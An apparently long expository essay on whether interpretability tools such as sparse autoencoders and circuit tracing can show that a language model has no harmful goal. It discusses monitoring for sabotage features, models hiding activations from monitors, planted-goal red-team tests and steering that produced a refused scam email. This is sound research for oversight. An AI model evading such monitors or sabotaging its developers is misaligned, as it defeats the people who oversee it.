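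However, a model that pursued one aim flexibly, through long plans and in unfamiliar settings, would probably have to represent that aim somewhere to check its plans against it. Nanda expects models to contain a long tail of messy, half-learned rules, but he has guessed that important capabilities such as deception belong to the cleaner part of the model, though he was not sure. If he is right, this premise is more likely to hold for the scheming model that people fear most than for one with a diffuse bad tendency.

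The argument must also cover inputs nobody has tested. Enumerative safety was attractive because it replaced an endless set of inputs with a finite set of parts. But an SAE learns those parts from activations on a sample of text, not from the model's weights. An unusual input can push activations in directions that hardly occurred in that sample, and the SAE will then leave them out of its reconstruction or describe them with the wrong features. The argument therefore holds only for inputs like those in the sample.

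### What a proof can guarantee

A mathematical proof about the weights would cover every input. Olah noted that for small enough circuits, claims about behaviour become questions of mathematical reasoning. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 very small transformers, each with one attention layer and no MLP layers, to output the largest number in a short list. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, they proved lower bounds on how often each model is right over all possible lists.

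There are about 17 million lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, so a computer can run the model on every one. This is a valid proof that requires no understanding of the model, but it soon becomes impossible as the lists get longer. There are about 10³⁶ lists of twenty numbers. A shorter proof uses the mechanism these models share, in which the attention layer gives most weight to the largest number and copies it to the output. Someone who knows this can examine the model's weights to see how reliably larger numbers get more attention than smaller ones, and bound the errors for huge groups of lists at once.

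Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. The main obstacle was noise, small irregularities in the weights that no explanation covers. A proof has to allow for these combining in the worst possible way, and the worst-case errors add up from one step to the next until the bound guarantees very little.

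*Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, extended the approach to networks with one hidden layer that combine two rearrangements of five objects. That task has only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained.

These guarantees cover models with thousands of weights, while commercial models have billions or more. They also require a task with a definite right answer for every input. Nobody has a formula for which replies in a conversation would serve a harmful goal, so it is unclear what theorem one would need to prove about a language model. Theorists have also shown that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains certain kinds of network can plant a flaw that no feasible test will find.

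### Grosse's sketch of a safety case

A developer could make a useful argument without proving that a model has no misaligned goal. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, Grosse (2024) tried to write such an argument for Anthropic, using interpretability as the main evidence. ASL-4 is a level in the company's safety policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. The sketch is written like a finished safety case, but its experiments are imaginary. Grosse wanted to show what such a document would have to contain. He did not present it as company policy, and he thought it did not fully address the risk of sabotage.

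In the sketch, researchers train an SAE or something similar on the model and look for worrying features, using automatic labels to help. They also instruct or perturb the model to be misaligned and see which features become active. They then sort the features by level of concern. A high-concern feature represents something like the intent to carry out a harmful plan, and it should almost never be active in ordinary use. A medium-concern feature is a problem only in some contexts. Deception, for example, is fine when the model is playing a dishonest car salesman, but not when it is vouching for a piece of code.

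The developer then monitors these features whenever the model is used, inside or outside the company. If the features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. The threshold has to be low because a single act of sabotage could be catastrophic, but this means that even rare false alarms could trigger a withdrawal. At a million sessions a day, a feature that activates harmlessly in one session in a million would exceed the threshold within about a week.

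The argument depends on the claim that the model cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitoring and a detailed analysis of the session. To support this claim, researchers test the method on models in which they have planted goals. The monitoring must flag these models, and switching off the features of concern must stop the bad behaviour. In another test, a red team trains a model to misbehave in one context while evading detection, and a blue team tries to catch it. Researchers also steer the model to be confident that it is being tested, or that nobody is watching, to see whether it behaves differently.

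Grosse added a rule that the developer must never use the monitored features in training, because penalising them could teach a model to carry out the same plan through other features. Without that training signal, Grosse argued, a model would need an implausible ability to hide its own activations, though he noted that a real safety case would have to justify this claim. A reader of the sketch proposed testing this ability by asking models to write a travel guide to San Francisco while keeping their Golden Gate Bridge feature as inactive as possible, and seeing whether larger models are better at it.

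The sketch requires much less than enumerative safety. The dictionary does not have to be complete, as long as it includes features the model needs to commit sabotage. Untested inputs are also less of a problem, because the monitoring runs on each real input as it arrives. The sketch still depends on the assumption that sabotage has recognisable features, and the critics concentrated on that.

One critic asked how anyone would find features of high concern. Dictionary learning finds features that are active in the data, and features of high concern are, by definition, almost never active. Researchers would have to look for them in the model before safety training, in transcripts of harmful acts that the model did not write, or in runs where they prompt or steer it to misbehave. Each approach works only if the same features are active when the model misbehaves on its own. Prompting also requires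 a model that will attempt a catastrophe when asked, which no developer wants.

The reply was that the sketch had listed this as an open problem, and that it was unclear whether anyone would solve it. Single features that indicate bad intent clearly enough might be very hard to find. In that case, according to the reply, the monitoring could use circuits or rules about combinations of features, such as an alarm when a feature for harmful intent is active while the features that attribute a thought to a fictional character are not.

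Another critic, in the online discussion of the sketch, doubted that the features must be active before a model commits sabotage. If switching off a feature stops a model with a planted goal from misbehaving, then that model needed the feature, but other models might not. Some other combination of features might produce sabotage, the researchers might have missed a relevant feature, or the cause might not be a feature in any useful sense. The critic also expected the evidence to weaken as models improved, because more intelligent systems would find more ways to do harm.

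The sketch supports the claim with the switching-off test, which the critic had already taken into account. Another commenter offered a more careful defence, which supposes that a single feature proved necessary for misbehaviour in every one of a diverse and realistic set of planted-goal models, and that researchers had found it without much tuning to those cases. The commenter would then be more than 80 per cent confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt, which would cut the risk by a factor of five or more. But the commenter thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature, and worried that it might raise too many false alarms or that the planted-goal models might deliberately route their misbehaviour through one feature to mislead the researchers. This defence supports a claim of reduced risk, which is much weaker than the claim that the model *cannot* act unseen.

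Anthropic later wrote a safety case about a real model, a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. Bowman (2025) described the work in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The report took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and ran to 60 pages. It was organised around nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm, not around a list of the model's contents. Working with real deployments revealed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed. Bowman also found the usual division of safety cases into capability, alignment and control arguments inadequate for current models. Anthropic intended the pilot to expose such difficulties before its policy required a safety case.

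### Nanda on proving a negative

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. In 2025, prompted by Amodei's essay on the urgency of interpretability, he explained why he had changed his mind. The argument for his earlier view was that a deceptive model can say whatever its developers want to hear, but faking its thoughts would be much harder. Nanda agreed that this is a serious weakness of behavioural tests, but objected that people who made the argument were holding interpretability to a lower standard than those tests.

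Nanda's main point was that researchers who find a circuit for deception have learned something important, but if they look for one and fail, they cannot tell whether it is absent or they missed it. He asked whether they would have to understand 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of a model before a failed search meant anything. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he saw no way to reach that with the field's current methods. SAEs make errors, nobody has a true description of a model to check against, and a capable model might learn to make its computations opaque to a particular tool.

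One reader suggested that if researchers ever understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, which might contain a deception circuit. Nanda thought this might work under a stricter notion of understanding than the present one. With today's methods, the exact strengths of features could still produce unexplained behaviour, as could features whose labels are slightly wrong. Many parts that make sense separately could also combine to produce something nobody expects. But his main doubt was whether anyone could understand that much of a model.

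Nanda still thought interpretability was useful as one of several layers of defence. A probe, which is a classifier trained to recognise one dangerous property in a model's activations, takes little compute to run. It could check everything a model does and pass suspicious cases to a slower and more expensive reviewer. Researchers could also steer a model's activations so that it treats a test as real use, which would make behavioural tests more informative. When a model did something strange, they could look inside it for possible causes and confirm them by other means. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

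The value of an extra layer depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. If two methods each miss 20 per cent of harmful goals, together they miss only 4 per cent if they fail independently, but still 20 per cent if they fail on the same goals. Nanda expected interpretability to help even if it was no more accurate than other methods, provided it made different mistakes.

He could not predict what large numbers of AI systems might achieve in interpretability research in the long run, with enough labour to inspect every entry in a dictionary. He accepted that they might find something much better, but argued against relying on interpretability alone in the meantime.

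### How much a clean audit is worth

Wiblin summed up Nanda's hope for monitoring as picking up 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time. If we read that as two independent chances of failure, it comes to 81 per cent detection for any one concept. Suppose, then, that an audit detects 80 per cent of harmful goals and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of models without one. Suppose also that before the audit we put the chance of a harmful goal at 10 per cent. In a thousand such models, we would expect the following:

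| | Alarm | Clean audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful goal | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No harmful goal | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 875 models with a clean audit, 20 have a harmful goal, or about 2.3 per cent. The audit has usefully reduced the risk to less than a quarter of the starting estimate, but it has not shown that the goal is absent. A risk of one in 44 might be far too high for a model that millions of people use, or that writes its developer's code. The remaining risk also depends on the starting estimate. If that were 50 per cent, a clean audit would leave a risk of about 17 per cent.

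The developer would need to detect about 99.1 per cent of harmful goals to reduce the risk from 10 per cent to one in a thousand with a single audit and the same false-alarm rate. The detection rate is also hard to establish. Researchers estimate it by planting goals in models and counting how many the audit finds, so the number of planted goals limits what they can conclude.

An audit that finds all of 20 planted goals could still have a miss rate of up to about 14 per cent on such goals, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If it misses a share m of them, the chance of catching 20 in a row is (1 − m)²⁰, which is about 5 per cent when m is 14 per cent. This assumes that the 20 cases are independent. If one team planted them all by the same method, they may be equivalent to far fewer independent cases.

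Real test sets are often smaller than 20. Grosse's sketch had three models with planted goals, and one of its critics objected that three successes still left roughly a one-third chance of complete failure on the real model. The critic called that a naive estimate, but the worry is sound, because three out of three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63 per cent. In a 2026 test of its own auditing process, Anthropic also used three models trained for sabotage, along with two harmless ones, and did not train the sabotage models to hide. An audit would have to find around 350 planted goals without missing any to support a detection rate of 99.1 per cent.

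Even 350 successes would be evidence only about goals like the planted ones. Researchers choose a planted goal and train it in directly, while a goal that arose by accident in ordinary training might be more diffuse, or entangled with useful abilities. The statistics cannot correct for this difference, because they treat the real goal as another draw from the same collection as the planted ones. Suppose an audit catches every planted goal but flags accidental ones only 5 per cent of the time, the same as its rate of false alarms. A clean result then leaves the chance of a harmful goal unchanged at 10 per cent.

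## Feature maps of production models and how much they cover

A feature map can show that a model has no harmful goal only if the dictionary of features is complete. Since 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have trained very large dictionaries on their own models. Anthropic and OpenAI have each measured some of what their dictionaries leave out and found that a lot was missing.

### Three dictionaries for one layer

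Templeton and colleagues published their map of Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and reissued it as a preprint in May 2026, long after Anthropic had replaced the model. The numbers are therefore out of date, but the coverage test is still worth examining in detail because it links the size of a dictionary to how rare the concepts in it are.

They trained their SAEs on the residual stream at a single point halfway through the model. The stream is smaller than an MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold interesting, abstract features. They also believed that large models spread many features across several layers. Because the stream adds up the outputs of earlier layers, it includes whatever those layers have contributed to such a feature. If later layers complete the feature, an SAE at the middle layer captures only part of it.

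They trained three SAEs of different sizes:

| Entries in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many entries as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live features. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was not active on any token in a sample of 10 million, so a working feature can be counted as dead if its concept is rare. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has about a 1 per cent chance of being active anywhere in such a sample. But most of the 22 million dead entries were probably real failures of training. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used the same definition for a dictionary about half the size, trained on OpenAI's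 GPT-4, and found that only 7 per cent of its features were dead.

In all three Sonnet SAEs, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations, which is their average squared distance from the mean activation. Because variance squares distances, the remaining error of up to 35 per cent can be about 59 per cent as long as an activation's typical distance from the mean. This error could be noise, features that the dictionary lacks, or something that does not have the form of a feature.

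### Tests of individual features

Templeton and colleagues tested specificity on only four features, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model in the same family, graded each activation from 0, where the label was unrelated to the passage, to 3, where it cleanly identified the text that activated the feature. Weak activations got poorer grades, for which the researchers gave several possible explanations: a feature's strength might reflect the model's confidence, other features might interfere, the SAE might separate concepts imperfectly, or the labels might be slightly wrong.

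To avoid relying on hand-picked features, they drew 100 features and 100 of the model's neurons at random. Claude 3 Opus explained each one, then used the explanation to predict its activity on new text. On average, the predictions were significantly more accurate for features than for neurons. This is good evidence that the dictionary was more readable than the neurons as they measured them, but we can infer little from an average about how many individual features had no usable explanation.

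The researchers did only a basic check of sensitivity, which matters more for showing that something is absent. They gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several other languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every example. That is impressive for an SAE feature, but the sentences name the bridge outright, whereas a lie in a model's answer usually doesn't include the word "lie". Templeton and colleagues also warned that many features may represent something narrower than their top passages suggest. Such features would stay inactive on much of the text that fits their labels.

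Gao and colleagues give an example of such a label from earlier work at OpenAI, for a feature that was active at the end of the phrases "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covered every use of "stop" scored well on the automatic test, because the word was there whenever the feature was active. The feature was inactive on most other uses of the word, but the test gave this too little weight. Gao and colleagues found that this kind of failure becomes more severe as dictionaries grow and their features become rarer and more specific. Checking for it requires running the explanation over large amounts of text on which the feature is inactive.

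When Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by setting the bridge feature to ten times its maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set a feature for scam emails to the same multiple, it wrote an urgent request for a million dollars, which it would normally refuse to do. To steer the model, they split each activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the remaining error, changed one feature in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. Everything the dictionary had failed to capture therefore continued to influence the output. Steering can confirm what a known feature does, but it works just as well when the dictionary is badly incomplete.

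They also compared features with a simpler method in seven cases where steering with a feature had worked. For each case, they built a direction for the same concept from one or two example texts, without an SAE. These directions worked about as well in two cases and failed in the other five. They did not claim a general advantage for features, since someone with more examples might do as well or better without them.

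In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues asked the model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off each active feature in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany". The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which is a sensible outline of the reasoning. But the Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was 97th. An auditor who read only the most active features would have missed most of these steps. Over this prompt and one other, the correlation between how active a feature was and how large an effect it had was only 0.12. A quick estimate of each feature's effect, calculated from the model's gradients, had a correlation of about 0.81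 with the real effect. The researchers acknowledge that the Kobe Bryant example is somewhat cherry-picked.

### The coverage test

To find out how many concepts had a feature, Templeton and colleagues needed families of concepts that they could list in full, such as cities or chemical elements. For each concept in a family, they did the following:

1. They gave the model a short phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which features were active on the last token.
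2. They took the five most active features and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of each from the texts on which it was active.
3. A person read the five explanations and judged whether any of them specifically picked out the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing about the feature.

The judge had to be fairly strict. An explanation that mentioned "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count, but one that mentioned such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman," just barely did.

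When asked, Claude 3 Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs in their largest dictionary, so roughly 13 boroughs had no feature of their own that the researchers could find.

The test can undercount coverage, because it misses a feature that ranks sixth in strength or has a poor explanation. It can also overcount, because it accepts a feature that covers only part of a concept. It also requires a complete list of concepts to check against. Such a list exists for the boroughs of London but not for the goals a language model might have, so the same method cannot measure what share of those goals a dictionary covers.

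### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Templeton and colleagues then studied what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four families (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), using only concepts that a single unambiguous word can express. They counted how often each word occurred in text similar to the SAEs' training data. These counts were crude, and the count for the element lead, for example, included uses of the verb.

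Common concepts almost always had a feature and rare ones almost never did. Larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. For each of the three SAEs, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. This threshold was similar in all four families. The curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided when the frequencies were rescaled by the number of live features.

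By this rule, the smallest dictionary has an even chance of including a concept that occurs about once in a million tokens. The largest, with 12 million live features, reaches concepts that occur about once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens, the required number of live features is about a billion, and

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{12{,}000{,}000} \approx 83,$$

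so the dictionary would need about 80 times as many live features. If 65 per cent of its entries were dead, as in the largest SAE, it would need nearly 3 billion entries in all. Even then the concept would have only about an even chance of being included. Olah guessed that he himself might be about this rare in ordinary text.

The computation needed to train an SAE is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. It grows faster than the number of features because larger SAEs need more steps. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE has to see a concept some fixed number of times to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of features. Eighty-three times as many features would then take 83², or roughly 7,000, times the computation. Gao and colleagues found slower growth on GPT-4, where the number of training tokens needed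 rose with about the 0.65th power of the number of features. That would reduce the factor to about 1,500, although they point out that this trend has to break down at some size. Both estimates are for a single layer.

It is not certain whether an SAE's chance of learning a feature for a concept depends on how often the concept appears in the SAE's training data or in the model's. The SAEs' training text closely resembled the text Anthropic used to train Claude 3 Sonnet, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. If the SAE's data matters, researchers could probably get a feature for a rare danger by adding text about it, but this easy remedy would only work for dangers that somebody has already thought of and can describe. If the model's data matters, adding text to the SAE's data would help less.

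The relation also helps explain why the dictionary had so many features for human deception, since people often write about lying. The Sonnet SAEs were more likely to miss features that matter only when the model is deployed, because their training data contained no conversations in the format people use with it.

### Concepts without a feature of their own

A model can represent a concept for which the dictionary has no feature, and the SAE's reconstruction can still preserve that information. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City. If one feature stands for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State, the two together are enough to identify it. A London borough without its own feature could similarly be represented by a combination of features for London, a compass direction and local government. The 60 per cent figure therefore measures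 how many boroughs have their own feature, and the reconstruction could preserve a much larger share of the model's knowledge of London.

This further weakens the argument that a model has no harmful aims, because such an aim could also be present in the reconstruction as a combination of features with harmless labels.

Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones already had. The smallest Sonnet dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. Other features covered new concepts. The two larger dictionaries had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. Because some of the added features come from splitting, the number of live features overstates the number of separate concepts. Later experiments have tested whether different SAEs trained on the same model find the same features.

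### The features for deception and power-seeking

Templeton and colleagues list dozens of features that might matter for safety. Ten fall under deception and social manipulation, with labels about people who mislead others, get close to someone for an ulterior motive, or seem benign but are dangerous. Claude models wrote most of these labels, and the grouping is loose, since one of the ten is "Text expressing an opinion, argument or stance on a topic". Seven more fall under power-seeking, including features for political revolution, the desire to seize power and villainous plots to take over the world. Another group concerns dangerous AI and includes a feature for an AI that pursues an instrumental goal with no regard for human values.

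The passages these labels are based on are mostly about people. The feature for "treacherous turns" responded to complaints about companies that add advertising once they dominate a market, and to a remark that a prosecutor need not keep a promise after the suspect has confessed. The top passages for "biding time" include lines about waiting years for the perfect moment to take revenge.

Templeton and colleagues did not think the existence of such features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They were more interested in when the features become active, for example when someone asks Claude about its goals and values, or in a model trained to misbehave in response to a signal.

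The researchers compiled the list through a targeted search, because there were too many features to inspect one by one. Usually they wrote a prompt on a topic of concern and looked at which features were most active. Sometimes they used several prompts and discarded features that were also active on unrelated ones. Claude helped by writing examples, including some of AIs that pretend to be good. This is an efficient way to find features for dangers that researchers can describe, but a feature for a danger that nobody thought to write a prompt about would remain among the millions that no person has read.

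"Scaling Monosemanticity" says it is "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short" of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and doubts whether a total number is even the right way to think about the problem. Two orders of magnitude above 12 million is 1.2 billion, which is close to Amodei's guess that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, though neither number was measured.

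### GPT-4 with its activations replaced

Two weeks after the Sonnet map, OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. Gao and colleagues trained it on 40 billion tokens, using the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the model. They replaced the sparsity penalty with a rule that keeps only the *k* strongest features for each token and sets the others to zero. This avoids shrinkage, because the loss no longer pushes down the strengths of the remaining features. To reduce dead features, they started training with the encoder and decoder matched to each other, and added a second loss that trained dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. With 7 per cent dead, the dictionary had about 15 million live features, somewhat more than the largest Sonnet dictionary had.

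In the most informative test, GPT-4 had to predict text from the SAE's reconstruction alone. The researchers ran the model up to the chosen layer, replaced each activation with its reconstruction, and ran the later layers on the result. Unlike in the steering experiments, they did not add the error back. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

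The GPT-4 dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, used in earlier studies, which compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the activations to zero. Almost any reconstruction scores well on this measure, because setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks a model. Suppose, for illustration, that the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the stream is set to zero. A reconstruction with a loss of 2.18 would recover 98.2 per cent of the difference, yet lowering a model's loss by 0.18 can take a large increase in training.

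The comparison with a tenth of the computing power gives a much better sense of the size of the gap, but it is still an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show which abilities the reconstruction damaged. The SAE could lose a very rare behaviour completely without visibly changing the score.

Gao and colleagues also fitted a formula for how the error depends on the number of features $n$ and the number active per token $k$:

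$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Here $L$ is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation, and the Greek letters are constants estimated from SAEs trained on GPT-4. The first term shrinks towards zero as the dictionary grows, but the second does not depend on $n$, so the error cannot fall below it. With these constants and 128 active features per token, the formula gives an error of about 23 per cent for 16 million features and about 18 per cent for an unlimited number, so adding features would not remove most of the error.

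The researchers had not expected the error to have a floor. They suggested that activations might contain other kinds of structure, or noise that is very hard to model. The formula cannot hold forever, since a dictionary with a separate entry for every possible activation would make no error, though it would be useless as an explanation. But within the range they tested, the floor suggests that adding features alone will not eliminate the error. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that the error falls more slowly as those dictionaries grow.

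They also tested how much of a model's performance remains if one keeps only what the explanations cover. They used GPT-2 small, an old and much simpler model, and explained each feature by a set of short token patterns. They then computed the features' strengths from these patterns instead of from the model's activations, rebuilt the activations and measured the loss. The loss was better than that of an account of the model based only on pairs of adjacent tokens, which is a weak baseline. Richer explanations would presumably do better, but the researchers needed a method that took little compute to run the test.

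Gao and colleagues also trained the SAE on passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. A plan that develops over a long conversation would not fit in such a passage. Many features, especially in GPT-4, were still active on unrelated things. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for general readers, estimates that a full map of a frontier model might take billions or even trillions of features. If it took one billion, 16 million would be 1.6 per cent of the map.

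### Tracing circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The Sonnet and GPT-4 dictionaries each described a single layer and left out how features affect one another. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that covers all layers and traces these effects. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's small commercial model.

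In place of an SAE they used a cross-layer transcoder. An SAE rebuilds the same activation that it reads. A transcoder reads the residual stream and predicts what the MLP layers will add to it. Each feature reads the stream at one layer $\ell'$ and can contribute to the output of the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

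where $a^{\ell'}$ is the list of feature strengths at layer $\ell'$ and each $W$ is a table of learned weights. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features across all layers. On average 235 were active per token, and the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder produces a replacement model whose parts are mostly readable. For a small research model with 18 layers, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a set of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong and easy ones, where it was at least 80 per cent confident. Errors in an early layer feed into the later ones and add up.

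To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the transcoder's error at each point, without explaining it, and keep the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens. These corrections force the corrected model's output to match the original's exactly, but the corrected model may still compute that output in a different way.

An attribution graph then shows each active feature as a point, with lines showing how much one feature contributes to another. A full graph can have millions of lines. Dropping the least influential points can usually reduce their number to a tenth while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

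Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to "Austin". To check the longer path in the real model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku's output changed to "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real, and a list of features alone could not have provided it.

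The graphs can also mislead. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt where transcoders trained separately on each layer showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing one another over many layers, while the cross-layer transcoder merged this sequence into a few early features. If the real model does have such a loop, the simpler graph omits it. When the researchers perturbed a feature, the effects in the corrected replacement and in the original model were reasonably similar one layer later, but diverged more with each further layer. The graphs also don't show why the model attends to one token and not another, because they are built with the attention patterns held fixed.

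Lindsey and colleagues report that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the published account captures only a small fraction of what the model does. When Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, features for the possible last word of the second line, such as "rabbit", were active before it began that line. They found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned its rhyme or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word, so failing to find a planning feature did not show that Haiku had no plan.

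They drew the same conclusion about safety audits. They were optimistic about auditing models for deception or covert goals, and thought they might "get lucky" and catch some problems. But they thought the method would very likely miss the computation that mattered, so finding nothing would be only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that a model is dangerous. For example, if an audit catches a harmful goal one time in four and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of harmless models, a clean result lowers the probability of a harmful goal from 10 per cent to about 8 per cent. The one-in-four rate is only an illustration, because explaining a quarter of prompts is not the same as detecting a quarter of harmful goals.

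### Gemma Scope 2

Haiku also had features that the Sonnet SAEs would have had little chance to learn. Lindsey and colleagues found features for harmful requests in general, which were active mainly in conversations between a user and the assistant. Haiku seems to have formed them during fine-tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, by combining its existing concepts for particular kinds of harm. A harmful goal that arose in fine-tuning might also be active mainly in conversations, so a dictionary trained only on ordinary text could miss it.

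Google DeepMind addressed this gap in its next large release, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3, a family of openly released models with between 270 million and 27 billion weights. The release also includes dictionaries trained on the outputs of the parts within each layer, and models that span several layers for tracing circuits. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, each SAE for a pretrained model has a counterpart adapted to the chat version. Researchers can therefore compare the two to look for what fine-tuning changed.

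The SAEs also use a newer training method called Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting dolls. The first few entries in the dictionary must produce a fair reconstruction by themselves, a larger group that includes them must produce a better one, and so on up to the full set. This makes the SAE more likely to keep broad concepts whole instead of splitting them all into narrow ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* reports that the method finds more useful concepts and fixes some flaws of earlier SAEs.

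Gemma Scope 2 covers far more of each model's depth than the single-layer maps of 2024 did. But if the relation that Templeton and colleagues found holds for Gemma 3, the rarest concepts will still be missing from the dictionaries at every layer. The main advantage of the release may be that it is open. Anyone with enough computing power can download Gemma 3 and its dictionaries and test whether a concept that the model uses has a feature. Nobody outside Anthropic could rerun the coverage test on Claude 3 Sonnet, because the company kept the model's weights private.

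## Experiments on whether feature dictionaries are complete, stable and correctly labelled

Most controlled tests of feature dictionaries use small open models, on which researchers can train many dictionaries and compare them. Several tests examine whether a dictionary lists every feature of the model. Others examine whether the labels are right, and one bears on whether a harmful concept would have its own feature.

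### The same data with a different random start

An SAE starts training with random weights, set by a number called the seed. If a language model had one set of features and the method found them all, two runs that differed only in their seeds should end with the same features, though in a different order.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on one MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open research model. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and both received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, but they did not learn the same set of features.

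They matched the features of the two dictionaries one to one, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. This is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder vectors, and counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. That allows an angle of about 46 degrees, but in a space of several hundred dimensions two unrelated directions are almost never that close. The two dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features. For a dictionary of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model, the figure was 30 per cent.

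The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as more SAEs were added. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Many of the unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automatic test. Its nearest available partner in the other dictionary responded to fragments of longer words. An auditor with only that second dictionary would have had no entry for those country names, solely because of the seed used in training.

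A larger repeat had more encouraging results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other 95 dictionaries. Most features reappeared in nearly every dictionary, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few fell in between.

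The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and their explanations mostly concerned word fragments, punctuation or capital letters. Removing them also harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable features did, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to allow for the difference in frequency.

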